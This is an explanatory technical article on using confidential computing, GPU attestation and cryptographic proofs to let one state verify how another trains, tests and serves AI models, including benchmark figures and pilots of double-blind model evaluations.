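# Confidential computing for AI verification: what it can guarantee, and against whom

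## What is confidential computing, and why use it to verify AI?

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. Encryption protects data on a disk or on its way through a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to compute with it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. A chip with confidential computing does the decrypted work inside an area that even the machine's owner cannot read, and it can sign a statement of which software it loaded there. Cloud companies offer this to customers who would rather not have to trust them. Researchers in AI governance have proposed using the same chips to let one party check how another trains and uses AI models.

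Such a check has to let one party learn whether another trained, tested or deployed a model as agreed, without exposing the inspected party's secrets. These include its code, its users' data and the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces, which are as easy to copy as any other file). Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares the problem with nuclear arms control, where inspectors had to look at sensitive weapons systems in person. Human inspectors remember what they see, whereas a program can carry out an inspection and pass on only the agreed result, and both sides can read its code before it runs. The inspecting side may have secrets too. A test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a developer who has seen the test beforehand can train the model to pass it.

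Suppose two rival states agree to serve only AI models that both have approved. One runs a large data centre and claims to serve only the approved model there. This state is the prover, the party whose AI computing is being checked and who usually owns the hardware. The other state is the verifier, who wants evidence that the prover is following the agreed rules. From outside, the verifier sees a building, a power line and encrypted network traffic. Questioning the model provides little evidence, because the prover could send the verifier's questions to the approved model and everyone else's to a different one.

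### What the hardware provides

The protected area of a processor is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. If the prover ran the approved model in a TEE, its administrators could not read users' prompts or alter the running program, though they could still switch the server off or unplug its network cable. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes two ways to build a TEE. Some chips block all other software from a region of memory. Others encrypt everything that leaves the processor for the memory chips and keep the keys in registers that no software can reach. With encrypted memory, the hypervisor (the program that divides one server into several virtual machines) still allocates memory but can read only scrambled data. It can also observe the pattern of addresses the processor accesses, which encryption does not hide. *Confidential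 Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, from the research institute RAND, describes the aim as keeping data and code safe even when an attacker has compromised the operating system.

On a server, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a complete virtual computer with its own operating system inside the protected area. The prover could move its existing serving software into a CVM with few changes, whereas older designs would have required a rewrite.

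Keeping the owner out is of little use to a verifier who does not know what is running inside the CVM. So as the CVM starts, the chip also records a hash of the software and settings it loads. This hash, called the measurement, is a short string that changes if even one bit of the input changes. Suppose the software refuses to load any weights except those with the approved model's hash. A verifier who has read that software and knows its measurement then knows which model the CVM can serve, without having seen the weights.

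The measurement has to come from the chip, since the prover could type in the expected value. An attestation is a measurement that the chip has signed with a key the chip maker vouches for, so a verifier in another country can check it. An AI server has several processors, so attesting it takes more than one signature. Users' privacy also depends on attestation, as Gloria Z points out. A program can forward every prompt to an outside server even when the chip's encryption works perfectly, so users can rely on the TEE's secrecy only if they know which program is handling their data.

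An attestation's signature is only as trustworthy as the key that produced it. The chip maker gives each chip a unique secret during manufacture and certifies the signing keys that belong to it. To check an attestation, the verifier follows the chain of certificates back to that secret and the maker's own master key. These form the root of trust, the component and key that the verifier has to trust without further checks. In the example, one of the two states may well have to trust a chip maker based in the other.

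The root of trust is part of the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In the prover's data centre, the TCB includes the processors and their firmware, the operating system inside the CVM, and the program that serves the model. A serious flaw in any of these might let the prover run something else behind an attestation that looks valid. A small TCB therefore helps a good deal, because people can examine it more thoroughly.

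### Plaintext inside the chip, and the cryptographic alternatives

Inside the TEE, the chip decrypts the weights and prompts and computes on them in the normal way, which makes the model a plaintext workload. Confidential computing can handle large models because the chip uses its usual circuits and number formats, and the extra work lies mostly in encrypting and decrypting the data that crosses the TEE's boundary. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) still lists the overhead of GPU-based TEEs at the scale of large language models as an open problem. The drawback of computing on decrypted data is that both secrecy and correctness depend on the hardware. Anyone who breaks into the chip can read the data, and anyone who extracts a signing key can attest to whatever they like.

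Cryptographers have developed three families of methods that rely on mathematics instead. The families differ in what they protect, which matters as much to a verifier as speed does.

| Method | What it hides, and from whom | Does it show that the computation was correct? | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Prompts, weights and code, from the machine's owner | Yes, for the attested software | The chip, its firmware and the maker's keys |
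| Fully homomorphic encryption | The prompt, from the server | No | Hard mathematical problems |
| Multi-party computation | The prompt, from each server separately | Not in the usual versions | Servers that do not pool their data |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The weights, from the verifier | Yes | Hard mathematical problems and a correct checking program |

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. The user encrypts a prompt, the server runs the model on the ciphertext, and only the user can decrypt the answer. The scheme that recent language-model systems use supports little more than addition and multiplication, so polynomials must approximate everything else in the model, such as the exponentials in its attention layers. Each multiplication also reduces the number of further multiplications the ciphertext can support, and the server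 must restore this capacity from time to time through bootstrapping, which requires a lot of computation.

In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), running a 128-token prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one) under encryption through Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, took 366.4 seconds on one NVIDIA H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the time for a prompt of that length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. An H100 can read the 16 gigabytes of such a model from memory in about 5 milliseconds, and an ordinary run over 128 tokens takes perhaps twice that, so a rough estimate is that TurboFHE's run on one chip is something like ten thousand times slower.

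A bigger obstacle than speed in the example is that FHE of this kind would not tell the verifier which model the prover's data centre ran, which is what the verifier needs to know. It would only hide the users' prompts from the data centre. Fan and colleagues assume a server that may try to read the data but follows the protocol, and they treat the weights as public.

Multi-party computation (MPC) splits the data into random-looking shares and gives one share to each of two or more servers. No server learns anything from its own share, and together they can compute the answer, but they must exchange data constantly. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran BERT and GPT-style models this way 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than the best earlier system of its type. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined MPC with FHE and cut the delay by a factor of 1.3 to 9.8 compared with earlier hybrids.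 These gains are relative to earlier encrypted systems. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of FHE and MPC over ordinary inference at two to four orders of magnitude.

Ma and colleagues assume two servers that do not collude and that both follow the protocol. If each state ran one server, it would look reasonable to assume no collusion, since rivals have little reason to pool their data. But verification is needed because one of the states might cheat, so it can't assume that both follow the protocol. Some versions of MPC withstand cheating, and Ma and colleagues point to one called SHARK, but their own speed figures assume that both servers follow the protocol.

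### Zero-knowledge proofs after FlashProve

Zero-knowledge proofs come closest to what the verifier needs. The prover publishes a commitment to the approved model's weights, which is a fingerprint that ties the prover to those weights without revealing them. With each reply, the prover supplies a proof that the committed model produced that reply from the given prompt. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer, so it does not have to trust the prover's chips. The trusted computing base shrinks to the checking program, which the verifier can write itself.

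For years such proofs were too slow to consider. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, at 388.3 seconds for a single inference on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B. As late as June 2026 Gloria Z put the slowdown from zero-knowledge proofs at several orders of magnitude, an estimate that is now out of date. In November Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Anthropic's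 *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) names compliance with AI pacing requirements (rules that limit the speed of AI development) as one possible use.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports ratios that look better still, on smaller models. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as inference on Qwen2.5-32B, and 17 to 21 times as long on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. But the baseline is a serving engine that Solberg wrote for the purpose. Compared with a widely used engine running Qwen2.5-32B in 8-bit numbers, proving takes about 90 times as long for a 4,096-token request, so the two systems are closer than their headline figures suggest.

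They also prove different things. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default a proof checks only that a single token is the one the model would have produced next if it always picked the most likely token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random sampling that most services use to choose tokens, and both accept a reply that someone has cut short. A Sable proof covers every token, the sampling, and the point at which the model stopped. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal the weights of a closed model. A busy service would produce that many very quickly, so a prover with secret weights could not use Sable as it stands.

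Both systems also require the prover to serve a special integer version of its model. The proofs deal with exact whole numbers, whereas AI chips normally compute with rounded decimals, whose last digits depend on the order in which the chip adds them. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original model at 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, Sable's integer versions of two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.7 percentage points, which many users would not notice. Still, the two states would have to approve the integer version, and the prover would have to rebuild its serving software around it.

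A factor of 72 rules out proving every reply in a large data centre, but not necessarily spot checks. If the prover had to record all its replies first, and the verifier then picked one in a thousand at random for proof, the extra computing would be roughly 7%. This would catch a prover that often substituted another model in the traffic it recorded, but would miss any traffic it left out of the record.

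Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a single challenge of 512 tokens takes 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens. A verifier could again sample, but it would check only a very small fraction of the run.

Zero-knowledge proofs also leave users' prompts readable to whoever runs the data centre. Among the systems measured here, none from the three cryptographic families both hides the prompts from the prover and shows the verifier which model ran. As long as its hardware remains secure, confidential computing does both, and it also applies to training. This combination, more than speed alone, is why it is often proposed for verifying AI.

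### From enclaves to AI chips

The first widely known version for ordinary computers was Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which appeared in 2015. SGX protects one process at a time. A programmer places only the sensitive part of an application in an "enclave", which keeps the TCB small. Early enclaves had little memory and needed purpose-built software, so they could not run large AI models. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) later extended protection to the whole virtual machine, and Arm has designed an equivalent for its newer processors. Protecting the whole virtual machine lets existing software run with few changes, but it adds an entire operating system to the TCB.

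Confidential computing was of little use for AI while its protection ended at the central processor, because a language model's weights and working data are usually in the memory of the GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA extended protection to the GPU with the H100, part of its Hopper generation, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. The H100 has its own identity key and attestation, and it can encrypt its link to the central processor so that an eavesdropping device picks up only ciphertext.

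Commercial demand funded this development. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built AI services on CVMs to show users that the company cannot read their requests. In a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research firm IDC, cited by Forough and colleagues, 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. A verification scheme could therefore build on hardware that AI companies are buying anyway. Harack thinks this hardware is probably good enough for checks on commercial models, but would not rely on current versions to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

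## How does an AI server prove which software it is running?

A typical AI server has two central processors (CPUs), eight GPUs and switches that connect the GPUs. Weights and prompts pass through most of these chips. In the running example, the prover starts a CVM on such a server, loads the approved model and serves users, while the verifier checks from another country. The prover's administrators control everything outside the CVM, including the hypervisor and the network, so every message between the verifier and the CVM passes through equipment they run.

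### The CPU's report

The hypervisor begins by copying a starting image, usually a small piece of virtual firmware, into the CVM's memory. The CPU hashes this image before the CVM runs its first instruction. On AMD chips a separate security processor does the hashing, and on Intel chips a module of Intel-signed software does it in a special processor mode. The firmware then hashes the next program, typically the operating system's kernel, before starting it, and the kernel can do the same for whatever it starts. Engineers call this measured boot. Each hash goes into a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

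new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ joins two strings. A malicious program that loads late can add entries to the record, but it cannot remove the entry that shows it was loaded. Intel's TDX has registers of this kind. AMD's SEV-SNP measures only the starting image in hardware, so developers usually put the hashes of the kernel and its settings inside that image, or store later hashes in a virtual security chip that runs in the CVM.

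The chain of hashes must extend to the model, because a kernel with the right hash could still start a modified serving program from the disk. Developers therefore add a hash of the whole read-only disk to the measured settings and store the approved weights' hash on that disk. Swapping the model then requires changing the disk, which changes the measurement.

So far the verifier trusts the CPU, its firmware and the measured software. The administrators supplied the starting image and can read all of it, so developers cannot hide a password or key in it. The key to the weights therefore arrives only at the end.

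The verifier now sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The CVM combines the nonce with a newly generated public key and passes a hash of the two to the CPU, which signs a report containing the hash, the measurement and the CPU's firmware version. Without the nonce, the prover could run the approved software once, save the report and present it again for years. The public key ties the report to a private key that exists only inside the CVM, so the verifier and users can send the CVM messages that the administrators cannot open. The administrators can read, delay or discard the report, but they cannot change it without breaking the signature. However, researchers with physical access to a server have forged such reports.

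### Bringing in the GPU

The CPU's report does not cover the GPU, and a CVM blocks attached devices from its memory by default, so the GPU has to establish its own identity. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how an H100 does this, using NVIDIA's open-source drivers, its patents and their own experiments. The GPU contains several small processors that start one after another, and each checks NVIDIA's signature on the next one's firmware before that firmware runs. During startup, the GPU derives an attestation key from its burned-in secret and hashes of its firmware, and it uses this key to sign its reports. The GPU's permanent identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which links each report to one physical chip.

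The driver in the CVM then sets up an encrypted session with the GPU using a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret even if someone records everything they send. The driver derives separate keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic and for each direction. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys for the H100.

A CVM normally passes data to a Hopper or Blackwell GPU through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the administrators can read, rather than letting the GPU read the CVM's memory directly. The CVM encrypts the data before placing it there, and the GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), every message also includes a tag that no longer matches if anyone alters the ciphertext. Both ends keep a counter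 that they use in the encryption, so a message fails the check if an attacker resends it. The administrators can still see how much data moves, in which direction and when. The verifier must also trust the NVIDIA driver, the GPU and the GPU's firmware.

Over this session, the CVM requests the GPU's report, which has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings. NVIDIA's engineers judged it impractical to measure everything in the GPU, so they chose a set of important registers. The report does not identify the model or the programs the GPU will run, because the CVM supplies both. Evidence about the model therefore comes from the CPU's measurement, while the GPU's report provides evidence that the data is going to a genuine NVIDIA chip in confidential mode. A GPU in debugging mode, which leaves its performance counters readable, fails the check.

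The GPU accepts no work until software in the CVM marks it as ready. But according to NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for driver version 580, users can also set this mark by hand. A verifier should therefore confirm that the measured software checks the GPU before marking it as ready.

### Certificates and the key to the weights

To trust the GPU's signature, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. Gu and colleagues point out that the driver supplies the upper part of this chain, so the checking software replaces the root with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver. It then checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It also downloads, from a second service, the measurements that NVIDIA expects for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the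 report. A match establishes that the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA published, but outsiders have little means of finding out what that firmware does.

The CPU's report also traces back to an Intel or AMD root certificate, so the verifier relies on at least two chip makers. The verifier also relies on NVIDIA's online services, and its requests could show NVIDIA which GPUs it is checking and when.

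Customers can run the GPU check inside the CVM or leave it to NVIDIA's remote attestation service. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the remote service can check the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements together. A state would presumably prefer to check the evidence itself, but it would still need NVIDIA's reference values and list of revoked certificates.

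The weights are stored on the disk in encrypted form. Once both reports pass, a key server encrypts the decryption key with the CVM's public key and sends it to the CVM. The CVM decrypts the weights, compares their hash with the approved one and copies them to the GPUs through the encrypted session. The administrators can infer the model's approximate size from the size of the encrypted file. Later they can monitor the volume and timing of users' traffic and the server's power consumption.

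Cloud customers need the key release because it keeps their weights away from the cloud company. The key release matters less in the example, where the prover probably owns both the weights and the server. The two states could agree that the verifier holds part of the key, so that the encrypted copy of the approved model could not start without a successful check. But the prover could keep another copy, or run a different model on another machine.

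According to NVIDIA, attestation normally happens once, at startup, so it does not slow down individual requests. The verifier can send a new nonce whenever it wants to check that the same CVM is still running.

### Hopper and Blackwell compared

| | Hopper, single-GPU mode | Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | Blackwell B200 and B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one CVM | 1 | 8 | Up to 8 |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
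| Traffic between GPUs | None | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| The GPU's on-package memory | Not encrypted | Not encrypted | No encryption documented |

GPU confidential computing can work across all eight GPUs in a server, although several governance papers from 2025 and 2026 state that it works on only one. That limit applied to early Hopper systems. NVIDIA then added the Protected PCIe mode, which assigns a server's eight GPUs and their four switches to a single CVM. This mode encrypts only PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. The GPUs exchange data in plaintext over NVLink, NVIDIA's much faster link between GPUs. NVIDIA notes that attestation in this mode also covers the switches, but someone who could tap the links inside the server could still read the data passing over them.

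Blackwell has encryption hardware built into NVLink, but software support came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still listed a limit of one GPU per CVM for the B200, which NVIDIA described as temporary. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that systems with eight B200s and full NVLink encryption were working on driver version 590. NVIDIA now lists eight-GPU support for both the B200 and the newer B300.

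Two standards, TDISP and IDE, are due to replace the bounce buffers eventually. They let a CVM give a GPU direct access to its private memory, while the hardware encrypts the PCIe link. Blackwell GPUs have the necessary circuits, but the CPU, the drivers and any switch in between must also support the standards. Gu and colleagues report that driver 590 still used bounce buffers on both GPU generations, and that Linux gained its first support for the new method in February 2026.

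Papers disagree on whether Blackwell encrypts the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the GPU's package. NVIDIA's own documents suggest that the B200 does not. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on PCIe and NVLink but never claim it for HBM, apart from one loose mention of keys for "GPU memories". The confusion may come from the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips mounted beside the processor. The release notes state that this card encrypts its traffic with external memory, while the otherwise nearly identical entry for the B200 has no such line. The claim that Blackwell encrypts GPU memory therefore seems true of this one product, but not of the chips that fill AI data centres.

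NVIDIA's engineers left the H100's HBM unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the processor, out of reach of ordinary probes. Access controls protect it instead. A firewall in the GPU stops the rest of the server from reading the protected region, and the GPU's own circuits cannot write data outside that region without encrypting the data first. Reading the memory physically would require opening the package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. A verifier should still assume that the HBM holds weights and prompts in plaintext.

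### Racks, clusters and other makers' chips

Eight GPUs are enough to serve most models. Eight B200s together have nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, and a model with a trillion parameters needs about one terabyte at one byte per parameter. But developers train their largest models on thousands of GPUs or more.

NVIDIA presents Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack from the generation after Blackwell, as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. It describes this in marketing terms and in far less detail than it gave for Hopper, so it is hard to judge how the rack attests itself as a unit or whether the memory is encrypted. NVIDIA also offers "confidential bare metal", in which an AI company controls and verifies a whole dedicated machine without having to trust the owner of the building. This suits a model developer that rents its servers, but it helps a verifier less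 if the developer is the party under inspection.

The protected areas do not merge beyond a single server or rack. Large clusters normally rely on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU, but NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell. Data therefore has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. A developer can still build a cluster from many CVMs linked by encrypted connections. The verifier would then have to check a report from every CVM and confirm that the measured software connects only to machines that have passed the same check.

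That route is slow. In tests on a B200, the encrypted path between CPU and GPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second, while servers of this class usually have a network card for each GPU that can carry about 50. Training across many servers could therefore slow down considerably unless the developer can keep most of the traffic inside each server. TDISP should remove this bottleneck once GPUs and network cards both support it.

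Much less is public about other makers' AI chips. Google runs some of its own private AI services on its TPUs inside protected enclaves, but Google designs the chips, operates them and provides the attestation. AMD has extended SEV-SNP so that a CVM can admit outside devices over TDISP. That covers the CPU's side of the connection, but the GPU also needs a confidential mode, which AMD's MI300 generation of AI chips did not offer. Huawei researchers have published a design for confidential computing on the company's Ascend chips. It is unclear whether any of the three companies lets an outside party complete the whole sequence described above on a large AI server. This is a serious gap for an agreement that includes China, since a Chinese prover may do much of its computing on Huawei hardware.

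### What outsiders could establish about NVIDIA's design

Most of NVIDIA's system is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University could read the source code of some drivers, but not the GPU's firmware or the main parts of CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU. Their server had eight H100s, but they tested one at a time because their system did not yet support more. They identified six paths by which data travels between the CVM and the GPU and looked for information that an administrator outside the CVM could read or change.

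The researchers found that bulk data was generally well protected on the paths they could observe, but the information around it was not. The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU's control processor, but the queues that hold those commands have plaintext labels. An administrator can use these labels to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to make it skip, repeat or reorder commands. Larger memory transfers took measurably longer, which could reveal their size. The driver's order to erase GPU memory is signed but readable, and the signal that the erasure is finished is unprotected. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA. They did not recover any weights or prompts, and did not show that someone could run different software behind a valid attestation.

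Gu and colleagues reached no conclusion about the data path that matters most for AI, in which CUDA moves the weights, the prompts and the GPU's programs. CUDA is closed-source, so they could see which keys it requested but had to infer from those what it should encrypt.

They also read all of the roughly 4.2 million addresses in the main block of control registers that a GPU exposes to its server. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned a value. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether any of these were dangerous.

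Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two internal processors switches on confidential mode and produces the attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents differ on this point. They think this doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right for a customer who trusts NVIDIA's firmware as a whole, but a state that wanted to audit the trusted computing base piece by piece would need to know which processor is responsible.

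### What it costs in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of how much confidential computing slows Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid used one server with Intel processors and eight B200s, and ran each workload on the same GPUs and disks, once with confidential computing and once without. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in finding a small slowdown. They tested only speed and assumed that the security works.

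With well-configured software, serving MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, was only about 3% slower on eight GPUs and 1.5% slower on four. These are medians of repeated runs with 32 simultaneous requests, each with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and a reply of about 2,000. The slowdown depends a lot on the workload. With replies of only 256 tokens, it rose to 14.4% on eight GPUs in a single run, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, and a short reply leaves less time over which to spread that delay. NVIDIA's own test of a larger model on B300s found slowdowns of between 1% and 7.5%.

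Standard software did much worse, losing 34 to 39% of its throughput when running Qwen3-8B on a single GPU. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU computes the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, and the loss fell below 1%. But they measured the improved figure on Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model that spends longer on each token and so would have been slowed less by the delay anyway.

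Launching work on the GPU also took longer in confidential mode, at 15.7 microseconds per launch instead of 3.45. One popular serving program makes about 185 launches for every step of text generation, which adds roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. In a synthetic test that imitated a language model, recording a long sequence of operations in advance and launching it as one unit reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. The arithmetic inside the GPU ran at practically full speed throughout.

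Engineers can do less to reduce the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Asad and Grunseid report that it lowers bandwidth by 10 to 18%, depending on the method of transfer. (They give a loss of 10% for one operation that is very common in training, but their own figures of 185 and 156 gigabytes per second imply nearly 16%.) Training involves a lot of NVLink traffic, and on eight GPUs it took 11 to 13% longer for two models with 41 and about 43 billion parameters, which the paper summarises as 10 to 13%. Training the smaller model in FP8, an 8-bit number format that some developers use to save time, took 24% longer, but the paper's headline range leaves this result out.

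For serving, these overheads are small next to the factor of about 72 for zero-knowledge proofs, and a prover could hardly object to the expense. No comparable figure exists for training at the largest scale, because Asad and Grunseid measured only workloads that ran on a single server.

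## What could a verifier check with it?

An attestation shows the verifier which software one server started, but the agreement in the example covers everything the prover does with its AI chips. The verifier therefore has to draw a conclusion about a whole country from statements about single servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks this problem into four subgoals. In its scheme, the prover first declares its large computing clusters and what it uses them for, and the verifier then checks the declarations. "Large" means roughly thousands of AI chips running for several months, so the scheme would not cover most universities and small companies.

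| What the verifier must establish | How the prover could cheat | What confidential computing could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate | It reports serving the approved model but serves another | Signed records of the model, code and data that the chips used |
| Declared uses comply with the rules | It truthfully declares a model that would fail a required safety test | Tests that expose neither the model nor the questions |
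| Known data centres have no undeclared uses | It trains a secret model on declared chips | Some help, if every chip has to account for its time |
| There are no hidden data centres | It trains a secret model in a building unknown to the verifier | Almost nothing |

If all four statements are true, the prover cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. But a prover that wants to cheat will do so where the verifier's checks are weakest, so Baker and colleagues estimate that the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance for the weakest subgoal. For example, flawless tests of the declared models would achieve little if the prover could easily hide a data centre.

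Confidential computing could in principle help with every check except finding hidden data centres. A chip can sign a statement about its own work, but the verifier has to know that the chip exists before asking for one. Baker and colleagues describe a partial exception, a chip that stops working properly unless it regularly receives a new licence. Such chips would be of little use in a secret building, but only if the prover couldn't tamper with them, and older chips would still run without a licence. Otherwise the verifier has to track chips from the factory onwards, or rely on satellite images, whistleblowers and spies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because few companies make AI chips and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

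Two states could also begin with a narrower promise, in which the prover commits only to running one public service on the approved model. The verifier could then ignore the rest of the prover's computing.

### Workload certificates

A workload certificate is a signed record of how a chip produced a particular result. It can link a trained model to the code and data used to train it, or a reply to the model and prompt that produced it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that such records could also state how much computing a training run used, which a verifier would need if the agreement capped that amount.

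Suppose the two states ban training on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. The prover supplies the training code, the data, and a declaration of which areas of memory will hold the weights and which will hold the data. Both states agree on a layer of system software that runs underneath the prover's code and is part of the measurement. During training, this software compares the declaration with what the chips are doing. At the end, it signs a certificate containing hashes of the code, the data and the finished weights. The verifier receives only this certificate, and the prover keeps the weights.

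The verifier can conclude that a model with a certain hash came from a dataset with a certain hash. To find out whether the dataset contains viral sequences, the verifier needs another program that scans the same data inside a TEE and releases a yes or no. Matching dataset hashes show that both results concern the same data. The model's hash can likewise link the training record to later safety tests and to the copy the prover serves to users.

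The declaration itself is hard to check. A prover could label a harmless file as the weights and hide the real ones among the training data, or train a banned model and encode it in innocent-looking output. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code has the usual structure of a training program and that the chips exchange data in the usual pattern, repeatedly combining their changes to the weights. The verifier may want to keep its checks secret so that the prover cannot design around them. In that case, the software could sign a log of the run, and the verifier could test the log later inside a TEE. Identifying disguised models and data remains an open research problem.

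A prover might also throw away an incriminating certificate. To detect this, each chip could keep a count of its certificates that can only go up, and the verifier would compare the count with the number it had received. Compute accounting, which checks whether the declared work adds up to what the chips could have done, could also reveal a gap. The count fails, however, if the prover can restart a chip without the agreed software. Workload certificates therefore need secure boot, which stops a chip from running unapproved system software, and the prover must be unable to turn it off unnoticed. Owners of current hardware can often turn it off. A limited open-source version exists, but Baker and colleagues only outline the complete scheme.

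### Confidential evaluations

In a confidential evaluation, the prover does not see the tests and the verifier does not see the weights. If approval of a model depended on a test of its knowledge of biological weapons, the verifier would supply the questions and the scoring program, and the prover would supply the weights and the code that runs them. Each side would check the attestation, then encrypt its part and send it to the CVM. Ideally only a score, or just a pass or fail, would leave the CVM. The verifier could then conclude that the model with a particular hash got that result, and could look for the same hash in the attestations of the servers that handle users' requests.

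The prover might worry that hidden questions are a way to extract its weights. Baker and colleagues propose limiting the result to very few bits and allowing the test to run the model but not to read individual weights. Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of evaluating AI models is at an early stage, so even an authentic score may be a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

In 2024, staff of the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic tried the procedure with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for joint work on private data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which used an H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret test. The participants,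 all on the same call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the evaluation. Moving the data and computing the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. The researcher who ran the test could see the model's entire architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Because no real secrets were at stake, the pilot tested the procedure more than the protection. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot fell short of its main goal, which was to protect both sides' actual confidential assets.

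Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to an exam that the student has not seen in advance. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, running on a single H100 with an Intel processor in Google's cloud. Two outside organisations tested it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from a reserve that no model had processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts for eliciting content that would be harmful in Singapore.

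*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two sides dealt with secret code. Each side wants to read the other's program before approving it, in case it leaks the prompts or the weights, but the programs may also contain trade secrets. AI code consists largely of standard operations from open-source libraries, so the proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code. A tool then confirms that the hidden parts call only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data anywhere.

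In the trial, Google could not fully meet this condition. Its serving software contained proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code or check it against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system exactly from its published source code, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so the company that owned the model and ran the servers also vouched for the evidence that it could not read the prompts. AVERI may have been right to accept this from a company with a reputation to lose, but a rival state could hardly accept it.

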